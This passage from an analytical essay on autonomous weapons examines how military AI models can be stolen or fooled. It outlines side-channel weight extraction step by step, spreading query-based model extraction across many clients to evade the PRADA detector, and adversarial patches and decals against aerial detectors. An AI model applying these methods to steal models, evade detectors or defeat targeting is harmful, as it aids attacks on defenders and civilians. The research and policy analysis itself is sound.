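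Zhang and colleagues expect AI to follow the same pattern, with frequent failures on both sides. They think software has an advantage over older equipment because an army can correct many weaknesses with an update instead of building a new device. Once someone detects a particular attack on a model, updating the model against that example is often trivial. On this view, critics who want to rule out a weapon would have to show both that an enemy can fool its software and that the enemy will find new tricks faster than the weapon's owners respond.

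The war in Ukraine has several examples of this competition. Ukrainian jamming had made Russian guided bombs less effective, but the bombs became significantly more accurate again in 2026. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) links the improvement to modernised satellite equipment. The National Guard's switch to cables is another response to jamming. Bondar finds that target-recognition models need continuous updates from real combat as the enemy changes its methods of evasion.

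Fedorov applies similar reasoning to copying. *Fedorov*, from the Slovenian news site 24ur, reports that he thinks Ukraine must keep starting new technology cycles before Russia can copy and mass-produce existing designs. If Ukraine manages this, a stolen model may be out of date by the time the thief can field it. That helps Ukraine against Russia, but it helps less against terrorists, who could do a lot of harm to undefended civilians with a copy of last year's software.

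How fast an army can respond to an attack depends on every step of the response. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing software patches, countermeasures and new tactics takes days to weeks. Installing a software update takes hours, and training personnel takes weeks. They call the time needed to notice the attack "highly variable", because it depends on luck, how often someone makes spot checks, and statistical alerts.

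Zhang and colleagues considered keeping several models ready so that an army could replace one if an enemy stole it. They concluded that this would generally do more harm than good, because each model would learn from only part of the data.

Their comparison also covers a narrower problem than the one autonomous weapons raise. They studied an enemy who hides a valuable target from a surveillance system, and they assumed that people would review every positive detection. They left decoys, which make a system see targets that aren't there, for later work. An army that fails to detect a hidden tank loses a chance to attack it, but if an enemy makes an autonomous weapon mistake an ambulance for a tank, people die before anyone reviews the detection. The conclusion from their experiments, that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies, doesn't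 cover the second case.

### A wrong attack cannot be patched

A software update can prevent further mistakes but can't undo the deaths that earlier ones caused. The comparison with wartime radar jamming is less reassuring because a jammed radar mostly deprives its owner of information, while an autonomous weapon acts on whatever information it has.

Defenders of the adaptation argument can answer that every weapon sometimes fails. Soldiers also attack the wrong people, and no army waits for a weapon that never fails. An army can limit the number of wrong attacks by withdrawing the weapon quickly. Suppose a fleet of drones makes 100 attacks a day and an enemy's trick sends one in twenty to a wrong target. If the army takes two days to notice and one more to ground the fleet, 15 attacks go wrong. If the patch then takes another two weeks, the army loses the use of its drones for that time,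 but no more attacks go wrong.

So quick patches matter mainly for military strength, while quick detection and withdrawal matter for safety. Zhang and colleagues could not assign a time to detection, and removing the datalink makes it harder. After the ten-drone test, Ukrainian forces had to send piloted drones to find out what had happened. The jamming argument therefore conflicts with the adaptation argument, because it supports using weapons that report nothing, while adaptation depends on learning quickly when weapons fail.

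The conflict is manageable for cheap drones that fly for a few minutes. Crews can watch the results from another aircraft, stop launching if something looks wrong, and load new software onto the next batch on the ground. None of this requires a link to the attacking drone. This approach works much less well for weapons that fly long distances or stay in the air for hours, because many may already be impossible to recall when the first report of a mistake arrives.

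Frequent updates also make testing harder. Areej notes that certification applies to a system under specified conditions at a given time, and means less once the system keeps learning in service. Much the same applies to a model that engineers retrain every few weeks. Mako adds that military institutions, which write rules for a piece of equipment, buy it and maintain it for years, were not designed for weapons whose abilities can change in a week. An army that wants both speed and safety would have to retest each new version almost as fast as it produces one.

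## Whether weapon software can be stolen and whether the copy is useful

The copying argument fails if armies can keep their files secret, or if a stolen model is of little use to the thief. A thief can break into a developer's or contractor's network, get help from an insider, capture the weapon, or send inputs to a working model until they can imitate it.

### How long it takes to copy a model

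The size of a model file is roughly the number of weights times the storage each one needs. An image-recognition model with 25 million weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each takes up 50 megabytes, and a connection that carries 10 megabytes a second can move it in 5 seconds. A model with a trillion weights, in the range of the largest language models, takes up 2 terabytes, and the same connection would need more than two days to move it.

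Developers often shrink onboard models further. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes how they reduce the precision of the weights, for example from 32 bits to 8, so that a model can run on a low-power board such as a Jetson. At 8 bits, the 25 million weights fit in 25 megabytes.

Once a thief has reached the files, the small models that run on weapons are easier to steal than large ones because they take less time to transfer. If a company limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte a second, stealing the trillion-weight model would take 23 days, and the company's security staff might well notice. Stealing the small model would take 45 seconds.

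### Intrusion and insiders

Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, note that attackers who already have access to a network often find ordinary hacking a more practical way to attack an AI system than mathematical tricks against the model. To steal the model, an intruder usually needs only a way in, stolen passwords and the location of the files.

AI developers rely on a lot of public code, which gives intruders an extra way in. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called "torchtriton" to the main public index of Python software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks, and the standard installer chose the public version by default. The fake package sent the attackers usernames, system settings and files from the user's home directory. It would also have had access to any model file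 stored there.

Hackers have stolen files from defence contractors. In 2016 the Chinese businessman Su Bin pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiring to break into the networks of American contractors, including Boeing, and steal data on military aircraft. The data described aircraft designs rather than trained models, but a model file on the same network would have been no harder to copy.

An insider can steal software without breaking in. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Google engineer Linwei Ding with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account. Weapon software may be more exposed than Google's, because soldiers and technicians near the front have to load it onto drones. If engineers retrain the AI model every few weeks, as the war in Ukraine has pushed them to do, many people handle each new version.

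Developers can encrypt the files, log every access and require two people to approve a transfer. Encryption does little against someone who legitimately has the key. Watermarking, which hides an identifying pattern in a model, can help an investigator trace a leaked copy but doesn't prevent the theft.

### What captured drones have revealed

In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth reconnaissance drone largely intact. Iran said it had taken control of the aircraft electronically, while US officials blamed a malfunction. In 2014 Iran displayed what it called a copy, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that closely resembled the RQ-170. The resemblance is decent evidence that Iran copied the airframe, but it is almost no help in judging whether Iran obtained the software, since engineers can copy an airframe without it.

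The war in Ukraine has produced many more captures, including some drones that contained AI. In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a new version of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, in Sumy Oblast. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that examiners found an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin computer that could compare camera images with stored models to select targets. They also found a radio modem, so the drone may not have been operating autonomously.

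Ukrainian examiners found that the V2U, another Russian drone, had enough computing power to run AI software but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control it. They didn't need to copy the model to learn this. Bondar (2026) combines this finding with the drone's behaviour in combat, including apparently independent target selection, and concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system.

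Russia examines Ukrainian drones in the same way. It has captured and dismantled a Hornet, an American-made strike drone that Ukraine uses against supply lines 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that volunteers from an organisation that trains Russian drone operators wrote a 100-page report on a downed Hornet's components. But Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that the Russians did not get the drone's software. The Hornet may have encrypted or erased its files, or the crash may have destroyed them. The Russians seem to have learned much less about the Hornet's software than the Ukrainians learned about the unencrypted Molniya's.

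In 2026 a Russian commander said his unit had shot down a Tekever AR3, a Portuguese reconnaissance drone, and that the drone had gone to a military research institute with most of its structure intact. Mediafax's *Rusia susține că a capturat o dronă occidentală rară* notes that nobody has independently confirmed the capture.

Reverse engineering is slow even with a good specimen. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes a Ukrainian defence ministry institution where specialists dismantle Russian weapons, map their internal systems and trace the parts to their makers. Reconstructing a technology can take months or years. Some electronic components are nearly impossible to decipher without proprietary information that manufacturers are often unwilling to share. The researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure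 usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three.

One capture gave the researchers an early warning. In 2025 a jet-powered Geran-3, a Russian development of the Shahed, ran out of fuel and landed in sand without exploding. It carried a camera and a mesh modem, which lets drones pass video and commands to one another. About half a year later, Russia began using jet engines and mesh modems in large numbers. The researchers had known what Russia was trying, but they couldn't tell from one aircraft whether or when Russia would use this equipment at scale.

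### How anti-tamper protection works

Someone who captures a drone can usually remove its storage chip and read it with ordinary equipment. Encryption makes the contents useless without the key, so the protection depends on where the key is stored. If the key is on the same chip as the files, encryption barely slows down whoever has the chip. Designers can instead put the key inside the processor or in a separate security chip, which decrypts data on request without revealing the key.

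A thief might then try to run their own program on the drone and have it request the decrypted model. Secure start-up is meant to prevent this. The processor begins with a small piece of code that nobody can change, which checks the digital signature on the next piece of software before running it. That software then checks the next piece. If a signature is wrong, the computer doesn't start or doesn't release the decryption key.

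A drone that starts by itself must still have the key on board. Operators can avoid storing it permanently by loading it before launch into memory that is erased when the power fails. A drone that loses power in a crash then loses its key. This gives less protection if the drone lands intact with a charged battery, as fixed-wing drones sometimes do.

With erasure on loss, a weapon destroys its encryption key when it detects that someone has opened its casing, that it has landed in the wrong place, or that it has exceeded its planned flight time. Destroying the key is much faster than overwriting the files. The trigger has to be reliable, because a false alarm disables the army's own weapon and a missed detection leaves the enemy with a working one. An autonomous weapon with no datalink also can't treat a lost connection as a sign of capture.

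Both sides in Ukraine reportedly use cruder methods. Khomenko's *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* reports that Ukrainian engineers found explosive traps wired to satellite terminals on Russian drones. Ukraine has put malware in its drones to burn out the USB port, block reprogramming or reveal the location of anyone who reuses one, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Trojan horse drones expose Russian operators after capture*. The evidence for the malware is weak. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* says the claim is based on a social-media video that appears to come from Russian sources.

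Anti-tamper protection can be useful even if an attacker eventually breaks it. If an army replaces its model every few months, protection that takes a year to break secures everything except what the old and new versions have in common. They could still share a lot, because engineers often retrain an existing model instead of starting again.

### Reading weights from a running chip

A chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. While it computes, its power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing, and the time each step takes can reveal the size of a layer. A side-channel attack uses this leakage to work out secret information without reading the file.

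The design of a neural network is fairly easy to recognise from the emissions of the device it runs on. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) ran 15 popular designs on a Jetson Nano and recorded its emissions. A model trained on the recordings could easily tell the designs apart.

Recovering the weights is much harder. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, did it for parts of a network on the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Their attack relies on the fact that a chip can't compute a whole layer at once. It multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products to a running total:

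s_j = s_{j−1} + w_j · x_j

Here x_j is an input the attacker knows, w_j is the weight they want, and s_j is the total after step j. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs the model on a very large number of known inputs and records the emissions each time.
2. They guess a value for the first weight and calculate what the first total would have been for each input.
3. They predict the strength of each emission, for instance from how many 1s the total contains in binary.
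4. They check how well the predictions match the recordings, and repeat this for every other possible value. The correct value should give the best match.
5. They use the recovered weight to calculate the next total and move on to the next weight.

On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues recovered 9,564 parameters from two layers of an image classifier that has millions. Each 16-bit weight had 35,330 plausible values, and finding the right one took up to 20 million recordings. Collecting the recordings took 10 days, aligning them took one or two more, and the analysis then took about six minutes per weight. On the Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters, all from the first layer. In later layers, that chip combines four 8-bit weights at each step, so the attacker may have to test about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256 values.

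At six minutes a weight, extracting a model with 25 million weights would take one computer about 285 years, or 1,000 computers about 104 days. Horvath and colleagues extrapolated from a partial attack and judged full extraction to be beyond their own computing resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), no known published attack has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device, meaning a small computer that runs a model on the spot. The paper equates a standard side-channel attack on the AES cipher with recovering one layer of 16 weights. Some current research still targets single weights. *Guess My Weight* (2026), for example, describes an attack that tries to recover all 32 bits of the first weight in the first layer.

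*Kraken* (2026) points out that a thief may not need to extract every weight. If a developer took a public model and retrained only its last few layers to recognise military vehicles, the thief could download the other layers and would have to extract only the retrained ones.

The attack also needs a captured board that still works and will process inputs for days, so a bad crash or a successful erasure would prevent it. Designers can add shielding or electrical noise, or shuffle the order of the multiplications. Shuffling and similar changes slow the computer down, which matters in a drone that has to steer towards a moving vehicle. When Horvath and colleagues reported the weakness to Nvidia, the company recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access, which an army can't do once a drone has come down on the enemy's side of the front.

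A state that has captured several working drones and badly wants a particular model could therefore plausibly use side-channel attacks to steal it, but an armed group is unlikely to get weapon software this way.

### Model extraction by many clients

Attackers can extract a model using only its answers to their queries, without access to the weights or the chip. Defenders of online models try to detect extraction from the pattern of queries. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, tested whether attackers could avoid detection by spreading their queries over many accounts. Several of the researchers work for the German branch of the defence company Thales, and they are concerned with military command systems.

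The attackers targeted a small neural network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.4 percent accuracy. A defence called PRADA checked whether the intervals between a client's queries followed the statistical pattern of ordinary use, but only once the client had sent at least 50 queries. The attackers had 2,500 queries in total.

| Scenario | Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | Share of attack queries detected (recall) | Combined score (F1) |
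| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One client sends every query | 100% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 400 clients take turns | none correct | 0% | 0% |
| 400 clients, and the defender pools their queries | 100% | 83.1% | 90.8% |
| Same, but 99% of the traffic is harmless | 1.0% | 99.3% | 2.0% |

Taking turns works because each of the 400 clients sends only six or seven queries, too few for the defence to start its test. Pooling all clients' queries solves that problem until the attackers add harmless traffic. In the last scenario, one query in a hundred is malicious and about one alarm in a hundred is correct, so flagging every query would work about as well. However, the attackers would have to send around 250,000 queries instead of 2,500 to hide the attack this way.

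The experiment is good evidence against one kind of detector, but it measured detection, not how well the stolen copy worked. Copying a model that finds vehicles in moving video is also much harder than copying one that sorts small, clean images of ten digits, and would probably take far more than 2,500 queries.

An enemy can't query a strike drone in flight in this way, because it has no public interface and they can observe only what it does. They could put out a decoy and see whether the drone turns towards it, but this gives a single yes-or-no result, and the drone usually explodes afterwards. Setting up 2,500 decoys would make no sense when the enemy could put that effort into bringing one drone down intact.

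Extraction becomes practical once a drone is captured. If the storage is encrypted but the drone still runs, its captors may be able to feed images into the camera connection and record the output. The model in Scaleout's demonstration ran at 30 images a second, and at that speed 2,500 queries would take 83 seconds, with no detector monitoring them. Designers can make this harder by having the computer accept images only from its own camera, although the captors could still point that camera at a screen. Designers can also expose only steering commands and not the model's confidence in each object.

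Spreading queries over many clients is more relevant to decision-support systems and other models that many units use over a network. Schwarzer and colleagues expect military networks to have large numbers of users and shared AI services, which would help attackers hide. But an attacker would first have to take over hundreds of accounts or devices on a restricted network, and anyone who could do that might have easier ways to get the model.

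### Keeping the model off the weapon

A model that never leaves a data centre can't be captured with a drone. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company's models for classified US military work will run only in the cloud, not on edge devices, "where there could be a possibility of usage for autonomous lethal weapons". OpenAI keeps control of the safety software around the models, and its own security-cleared staff are involved.

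OpenAI presents cloud-only deployment as a way to prevent misuse by the customer and doesn't discuss theft in the statement, but it also helps against several kinds of theft. An enemy who shoots down a drone gets no weights, the owner can log queries and cut off suspicious users, and a very large model takes days to copy. However, the files are kept in a few places that are worth a lot of effort to break into, and anyone who can send queries can still attempt an extraction attack.

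Running the model remotely also requires a datalink, which can be jammed, so an army that wants jam-resistant attacks will put some model on board. OpenAI relies on this to argue that models supplied under a cloud-only agreement can't power fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic disputes that the distinction between cloud and onboard systems is so clear. Transformer, citing The Atlantic, reports that drones can now reach cloud data centres through mesh networks, and that armed forces will want to keep them connected to the most powerful models whenever they can. A cloud model could also do most of the work that leads up to a strike, with software on the drone carrying out the last step.

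In such a split system, cloud deployment protects the large model, which may do the planning, but the enemy can still capture the small one. The small model is also the most useful part for someone who wants to build a drone that finds its own targets. Restricting frontier models to the cloud therefore does little to address the concern about copying, which is mainly about software that fits on a cheap board.

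### What the thief can do with it

To use a stolen model file in a weapon, a thief also needs an aircraft, a warhead, and code that prepares the camera images in the right format and turns the model's output into steering commands. Someone who captures a complete drone gets most of these parts together, but someone who downloads the weights from a contractor may get only the weights and have to build the rest. The model may also perform worse with a different camera or over different terrain.

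People who steal a weapon's design may also be able to remove its safeguards. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a 2024 paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, considers Israeli weapons whose makers require a person to approve each attack. O'Neill and his co-authors think skilled outsiders might override the approval step or build replicas without it, though not easily. They expect such replicas to be more basic than the originals and perhaps easier to counter.

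An opposing army may gain more from knowing how a weapon works than from having the weapon itself. It can use a stolen model to test ways of fooling the original. It can also find out which objects the weapon attacks and protect them, as the defenders of Zaporizhzhia did with their propane tanks. This knowledge goes out of date as the software changes, but a thief who gets the model file directly could develop a countermeasure sooner, especially if they can also steal each update.

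### Open models and commercial parts

Many potential thieves could more easily build their own weapon than steal the software for one. The RUSI paper says the software, hardware and expertise for a minimally functioning autonomous weapon are already widely available. It sorts autonomous weapons into three classes, and theft matters differently in each.

Builders of home-made weapons have little need to steal a model, because they can combine commercial components with open-source software. O'Neill and his co-authors show how little expertise this takes with the example of cat owners who built flaps that lock when the cat is carrying prey. One owner used YOLO, a free object-recognition program, and another learned to code for the project. The same kind of software can recognise military vehicles if the range of targets is narrow. In Mosul, the Islamic State group would have needed to recognise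 only two types of tank, because the only tanks in the city belonged to the Iraqi army. The paper rates home-made weapons as the class most likely to spread, but also as fragile and, when used singly, no great threat to a modern army.

Off-the-shelf weapons are finished military products, such as loitering munitions, that states sell or pass to allies. They are spreading quickly to anyone with enough money, including armed groups. Because buyers get the software legally or through a patron, theft matters less than export policy. RUSI considers Iran the greatest risk because of its record of arming groups such as the Houthis in Yemen. But RUSI also expects the war in Ukraine to speed up proliferation as states and criminals capture advanced weapons and reverse-engineer them.

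Specialised weapons, which the paper calls "boutique", include uncrewed aircraft designed to break through a major power's air defences. Their software would be well worth stealing, and a copy could reveal how to defeat them. But to use the copy in its own weapons, a thief would also need stealthy airframes, sensor networks and an industry able to maintain them. Few countries have these, so a stolen copy would mostly benefit other rich states.

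Weapons from Ukraine support the claim that developers can do a lot with public materials. The Decoder reports that the developers of ZIR, a Ukrainian target-recognition system, trained its software on publicly available data. The hardware is also commercial. Examiners found an Nvidia TX2 in a captured Lancet, in addition to the Jetson modules in the Shahed and the Molniya.

Sanctions have not kept such parts from Russia. The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026) reports that a Geran-4 shot down that August contained nearly 100 non-Russian components. Of the 12 with readable dates, seven were from 2026. In *AI implementation and booby traps*, Ukrainian officers say that all of Russia's air-attack weapons still depend on foreign parts, including the electronics that run their AI. An armed group couldn't match Russia's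 smuggling networks, but it would need far fewer parts.

An armed group would have the most trouble with quantity. O'Neill and his co-authors doubt that such a group could buy, convert and prepare very large numbers of drones without attracting attention. Their doubt is relevant to Russell's fear of mass attacks and gives some support to his proposal to watch for people stockpiling parts. Even if a group could copy the software for free, it would still have to buy and prepare the drones.

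The evidence so far suggests that stolen software matters least for simple weapons, since builders can start from public models. It probably matters more to a hostile army that wants to defeat a particular weapon or improve its own. Public models can't easily replace performance learned from combat, such as recognising a camouflaged vehicle through smoke. A thief who copied a model trained on years of footage from the front could gain that performance without collecting the footage. It is uncertain how useful such a copy would be, because people who know how much better the military models are have good reasons to keep that secret.

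### What evidence would settle the question

Investigators could check recovered weapons for stolen weights. Similar models trained separately from scratch normally end up with very different weights, so a close match between an armed group's model and a state's would be strong evidence of copying. Investigators would have to rule out a shared public starting point, since two models adapted from the same open model can have many nearly identical weights without any theft.

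A match would show that someone reused the software, but not that they needed it. To test whether a stolen model helps, a government could run a trial with several teams of similar skill and the same budget. Some would get only open models and public data, and others would also get a military model of the kind a thief might steal. Each team would build a recognition system for a new camera and airframe, then fly it against unfamiliar vehicles in bad weather, with decoys and civilian traffic. The trial would measure how often each system picks the right target, how often it picks a wrong one, and how long the team took to reach that accuracy. If the teams with only open models caught up within a few weeks, secrecy would do little to slow the spread of autonomous weapons. If they were still far behind after a year, protecting the files would be worth considerable expense.

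## Whether an enemy can fool a deployed model

An army that steals a weapon's model to defeat the weapon will mostly use it to find inputs that the model gets wrong. Such inputs are easy to find on a computer, but it is much less clear that an enemy can produce them outdoors, for a moving camera that somebody else controls. Most of the research is also about hiding objects from the model, although the worst outcome for an autonomous weapon is an attack on something it should not attack.

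### How small changes add up

The best-known way to make an evasion attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It turns an image x into an altered image x′:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. L is the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. ∇L, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε is the size of the step. The attacker therefore brightens every pixel where brightening makes the answer worse, darkens the others, and changes none of them by more than ε. Training uses much the same arithmetic, but it keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

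A linear classifier shows why tiny changes can be enough. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the model reports a tank whenever its score s is above zero. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, weights averaging 0.1 in size and ε = 0.01, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. An image of an empty field that scored −4 now scores 6, so the model reports a tank, although no pixel has changed by more than one percent of its range.

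Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights are 0.1 in size, noise that moves each input up or down by 0.01 typically shifts the score by about 0.1, a hundredth of the shift an attacker could cause with changes of that size. A model can therefore work well on grainy camera images and still fail when someone chooses the changes deliberately.

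Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a much larger ε of 0.25, it raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this: the networks it examined were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum above therefore explains a linear model's errors well and a deep network's only partly, but the method works on both.

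Developers can defend a model by including altered images in its training. In one of the 2014 experiments, this reduced a network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4 percent to 17.9 percent. When the improved network still misread a digit, its average confidence was 81.4 percent, so a weapon that fires only when its model is confident could still be fooled.

### What a stolen model is worth to an attacker

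Calculating the gradient requires the weights. Without them, an attacker has to work on a substitute model. In a 2022 RAND report, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this hinders the attacker. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of about 60,000 images, each 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object such as cars, dogs and ships. The network classified 73 percent of unaltered images correctly. They then attacked it with the gradient sign method, varying how much information the attacker had.

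| What the attacker had | Model's accuracy under attack | Fall in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights, and so the whole model (white-box) | 8% | 65 |
| The training data and the design, but not the weights | 10% | 63 |
| The design only | 15% | 58 |
| The training data only | 16% | 57 |
| Neither the design nor the data (black-box) | 18% | 55 |

The white-box attack left the model slightly less accurate than random guessing, which would be right 10 percent of the time with ten equally common classes. An attacker who had stolen nothing still did about 85 percent as much damage. For an attacker who already had the data and the design, the weights added only two points. Zhang and colleagues call the advantage from knowing such details minor and expect it to vary from case to case.

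The experiment probably understates how much an attacker gains by stealing the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 images are so uniform that it may have been easy to train a good substitute model. When they blurred the attacker's training images to imitate a different sensor, the black-box attack weakened by only two points. A real enemy who had not stolen the model would have to guess the camera, the height, the season and the list of vehicles all at once.

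Theft made more difference in a more realistic simulation. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, put decals on the roofs of simulated vehicles to fool two models that mark which pixels in an aerial image belong to a vehicle. Against one model, a decal designed with that model's own weights succeeded 15.2 percentage points more often than an ordinary decal of the same size, while a decal designed on the other model succeeded 6.0 points more often. Against the second model, the gains were 5.6 and 3.2 points. Each result comes from a single run, but they suggest that having the right weights can roughly double the benefit of an attack. A thief can also test patterns on the stolen model and discard those that fail, whereas an attacker with only a substitute model can't tell whether a pattern works until it faces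 the real weapon.

The RAND figures also suggest that replacing a stolen model helps very little if the new one is similar. If an army retrains its model with the same data and design, the thief still holds a close match for it, much like the attacker in the second row of the table. Accuracy under attack would then be around 10 percent instead of 8. In the test behind Zhang and colleagues' warning against spare models, three models each trained on a third of the data scored 10 to 12 percent under a black-box attack, against 18 percent for one model trained on all of it.

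They also tried shuffling the pixels before the model received them, in an order the attacker would find hard to replicate. This made attacks much less effective, but it reduced the model's accuracy by 20 percent when it wasn't under attack. If the model ran on a drone, an enemy who captured the drone could also get the shuffling order.

### Printed patches seen from the air

An enemy who hasn't broken into a drone can't change every pixel of its camera image, but they can print a pattern and fix it to a vehicle. So the field experiments matter more than those on CIFAR-10.

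Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a site with desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They designed patches against three detectors, with full knowledge of each. Detection fell almost to zero when they added the patches to images digitally, but printed patches did much worse. At about 100 feet, the printed patches could make a detector report the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, they stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

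The detectors were not ideal, since none had a category for Jeeps and one often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a patch. But the problem with distance is geometric. A patch of width s spans s/g image pixels, where g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, a two-metre decal spans about 36 pixels. If the same camera flies twice as high, the decal spans 18, and any finer detail in the pattern blurs together. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against long-range surveillance.

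They add that a vehicle would have to stay hidden almost continuously. Even if a patch worked in 99 percent of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still detect the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, which is enough to track it. This assumes errors in different frames are independent. But successive frames are nearly identical, so errors would probably cluster, and a vehicle might disappear for longer than the calculation implies.

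Unlike a surveillance aircraft, a strike drone flies towards its target, so the patch grows in its view. CSIS found that recognition software in Ukraine picks up targets from a kilometre away on average. But a patch that starts working at 30 metres would take effect only a second and a half before impact if the drone flew at 20 metres a second. Even if the software then lost the vehicle, the drone might still hit it.

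Newer tests suggest that distance protects a detector somewhat less than earlier tests indicated. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed patches on and around three real cars and filmed them from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. Roof patches of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres reduced the detector's score for the presence of an object to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level from 40 metres, and to between 21 and 75 percent from 60 metres. Patterned strips laid around the car worked best in digital tests but did worse than the roof patches outdoors.

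These figures describe detection scores rather than the number of cars missed, and a detector may still report a car whose score has fallen. The attackers also had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, which Woo and Lee acknowledge is not the most recent. Part of the effect may not depend on optimising the pattern, since a random pattern on the roof reduced the score by 29 percent in their digital test, compared with 73 percent for the optimised one.

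Shrestha and colleagues checked for this more thoroughly. In their simulation, no decal beat an ordinary object of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points against any of the four detectors. Decals did better against some of the models that label individual pixels. Against one of these, their success rate was 69 percent at heights of 19 to 30 metres but 4 percent at 50 to 63 metres.

They then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to those heights. The decal failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. Its true success rate could still have been as high as 13.3 percent, the 95 percent upper confidence limit given by (1 − p)²¹ = 0.05. The simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so the test was too small to show that printing had weakened the attack.

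Their simulation also helps explain why published pictures of such attacks look so impressive. They selected 24 views of vehicles and designed a separate printable pattern for each, and all 24 patterns worked. A single printable pattern used for every vehicle and viewpoint worked in 42 percent of the same views. The lower figure is the relevant one because an enemy doesn't know in advance from which angle and height a weapon will first photograph the target.

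Much of the other recent work on camouflage has not been tested realistically. The "real-world tests" in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents patterns for defence use but explicitly does not claim that they would hide anyone outdoors. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that its patterned clothing significantly reduces detection in drone reconnaissance, and says that most earlier studies neglected real-world conditions. Printed patches can work well against a camera at close range, but the ones in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) were most effective at 1 to 1.5 metres, which is too close to help against a drone that has already found its target.

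The 2022 conclusion that hiding objects with these patterns is harder than academic work implies still looks about right for vehicles seen from a height. It holds less well for drones that fly low with good cameras, because a small patch then covers enough pixels to affect detection.

### Radar images and intercepted speech

Besides ordinary cameras, weapons and surveillance aircraft use synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes that a moving aircraft collects and works at night and through vegetation. To interfere with it, an enemy has to change the echoes. Corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes, do this by sending radar pulses straight back, creating a bright spot in the image.

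Zhang and colleagues simulated a reflector one foot wide at the centre of each vehicle in a set of radar images. This lowered a detector's mean average precision, a combined measure of whether it finds and correctly names objects, from 57 to 32 percent. Reflectors at random places had no measurable effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back up to 56 percent. A reflector may also draw analysts' attention to the vehicle, since they know that bright spots are usually man-made. An enemy with a transmitter could do better by sending false echoes, but these would fool a human analyst too, so this is not really a weakness of AI.

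In the experiments with speech, crude changes to the audio reduced accuracy more than a mathematical attack did. A system that identified Mandarin speakers from voice clips was right 82 percent of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues added a barely audible disturbance of the kind that makes transcription software output a chosen phrase, such as "continue forward" instead of "we plan on retreating". Accuracy in identifying speakers fell to 70 percent. Ordinary static reduced it to 56 percent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate by 10 percent, which listeners don't notice, reduced it to 32 percent.

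The comparison is a bit unfair to the mathematical attack, which was designed for transcription rather than speaker identification. A more serious problem is that background noise spoiled the disturbance when the team sent the clips by radio, and transcription of the unaltered clips failed as well. The team warned that newer attacks on speech systems were approaching practical use, so this result may be more outdated than the one on patches.

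### Combining sensors

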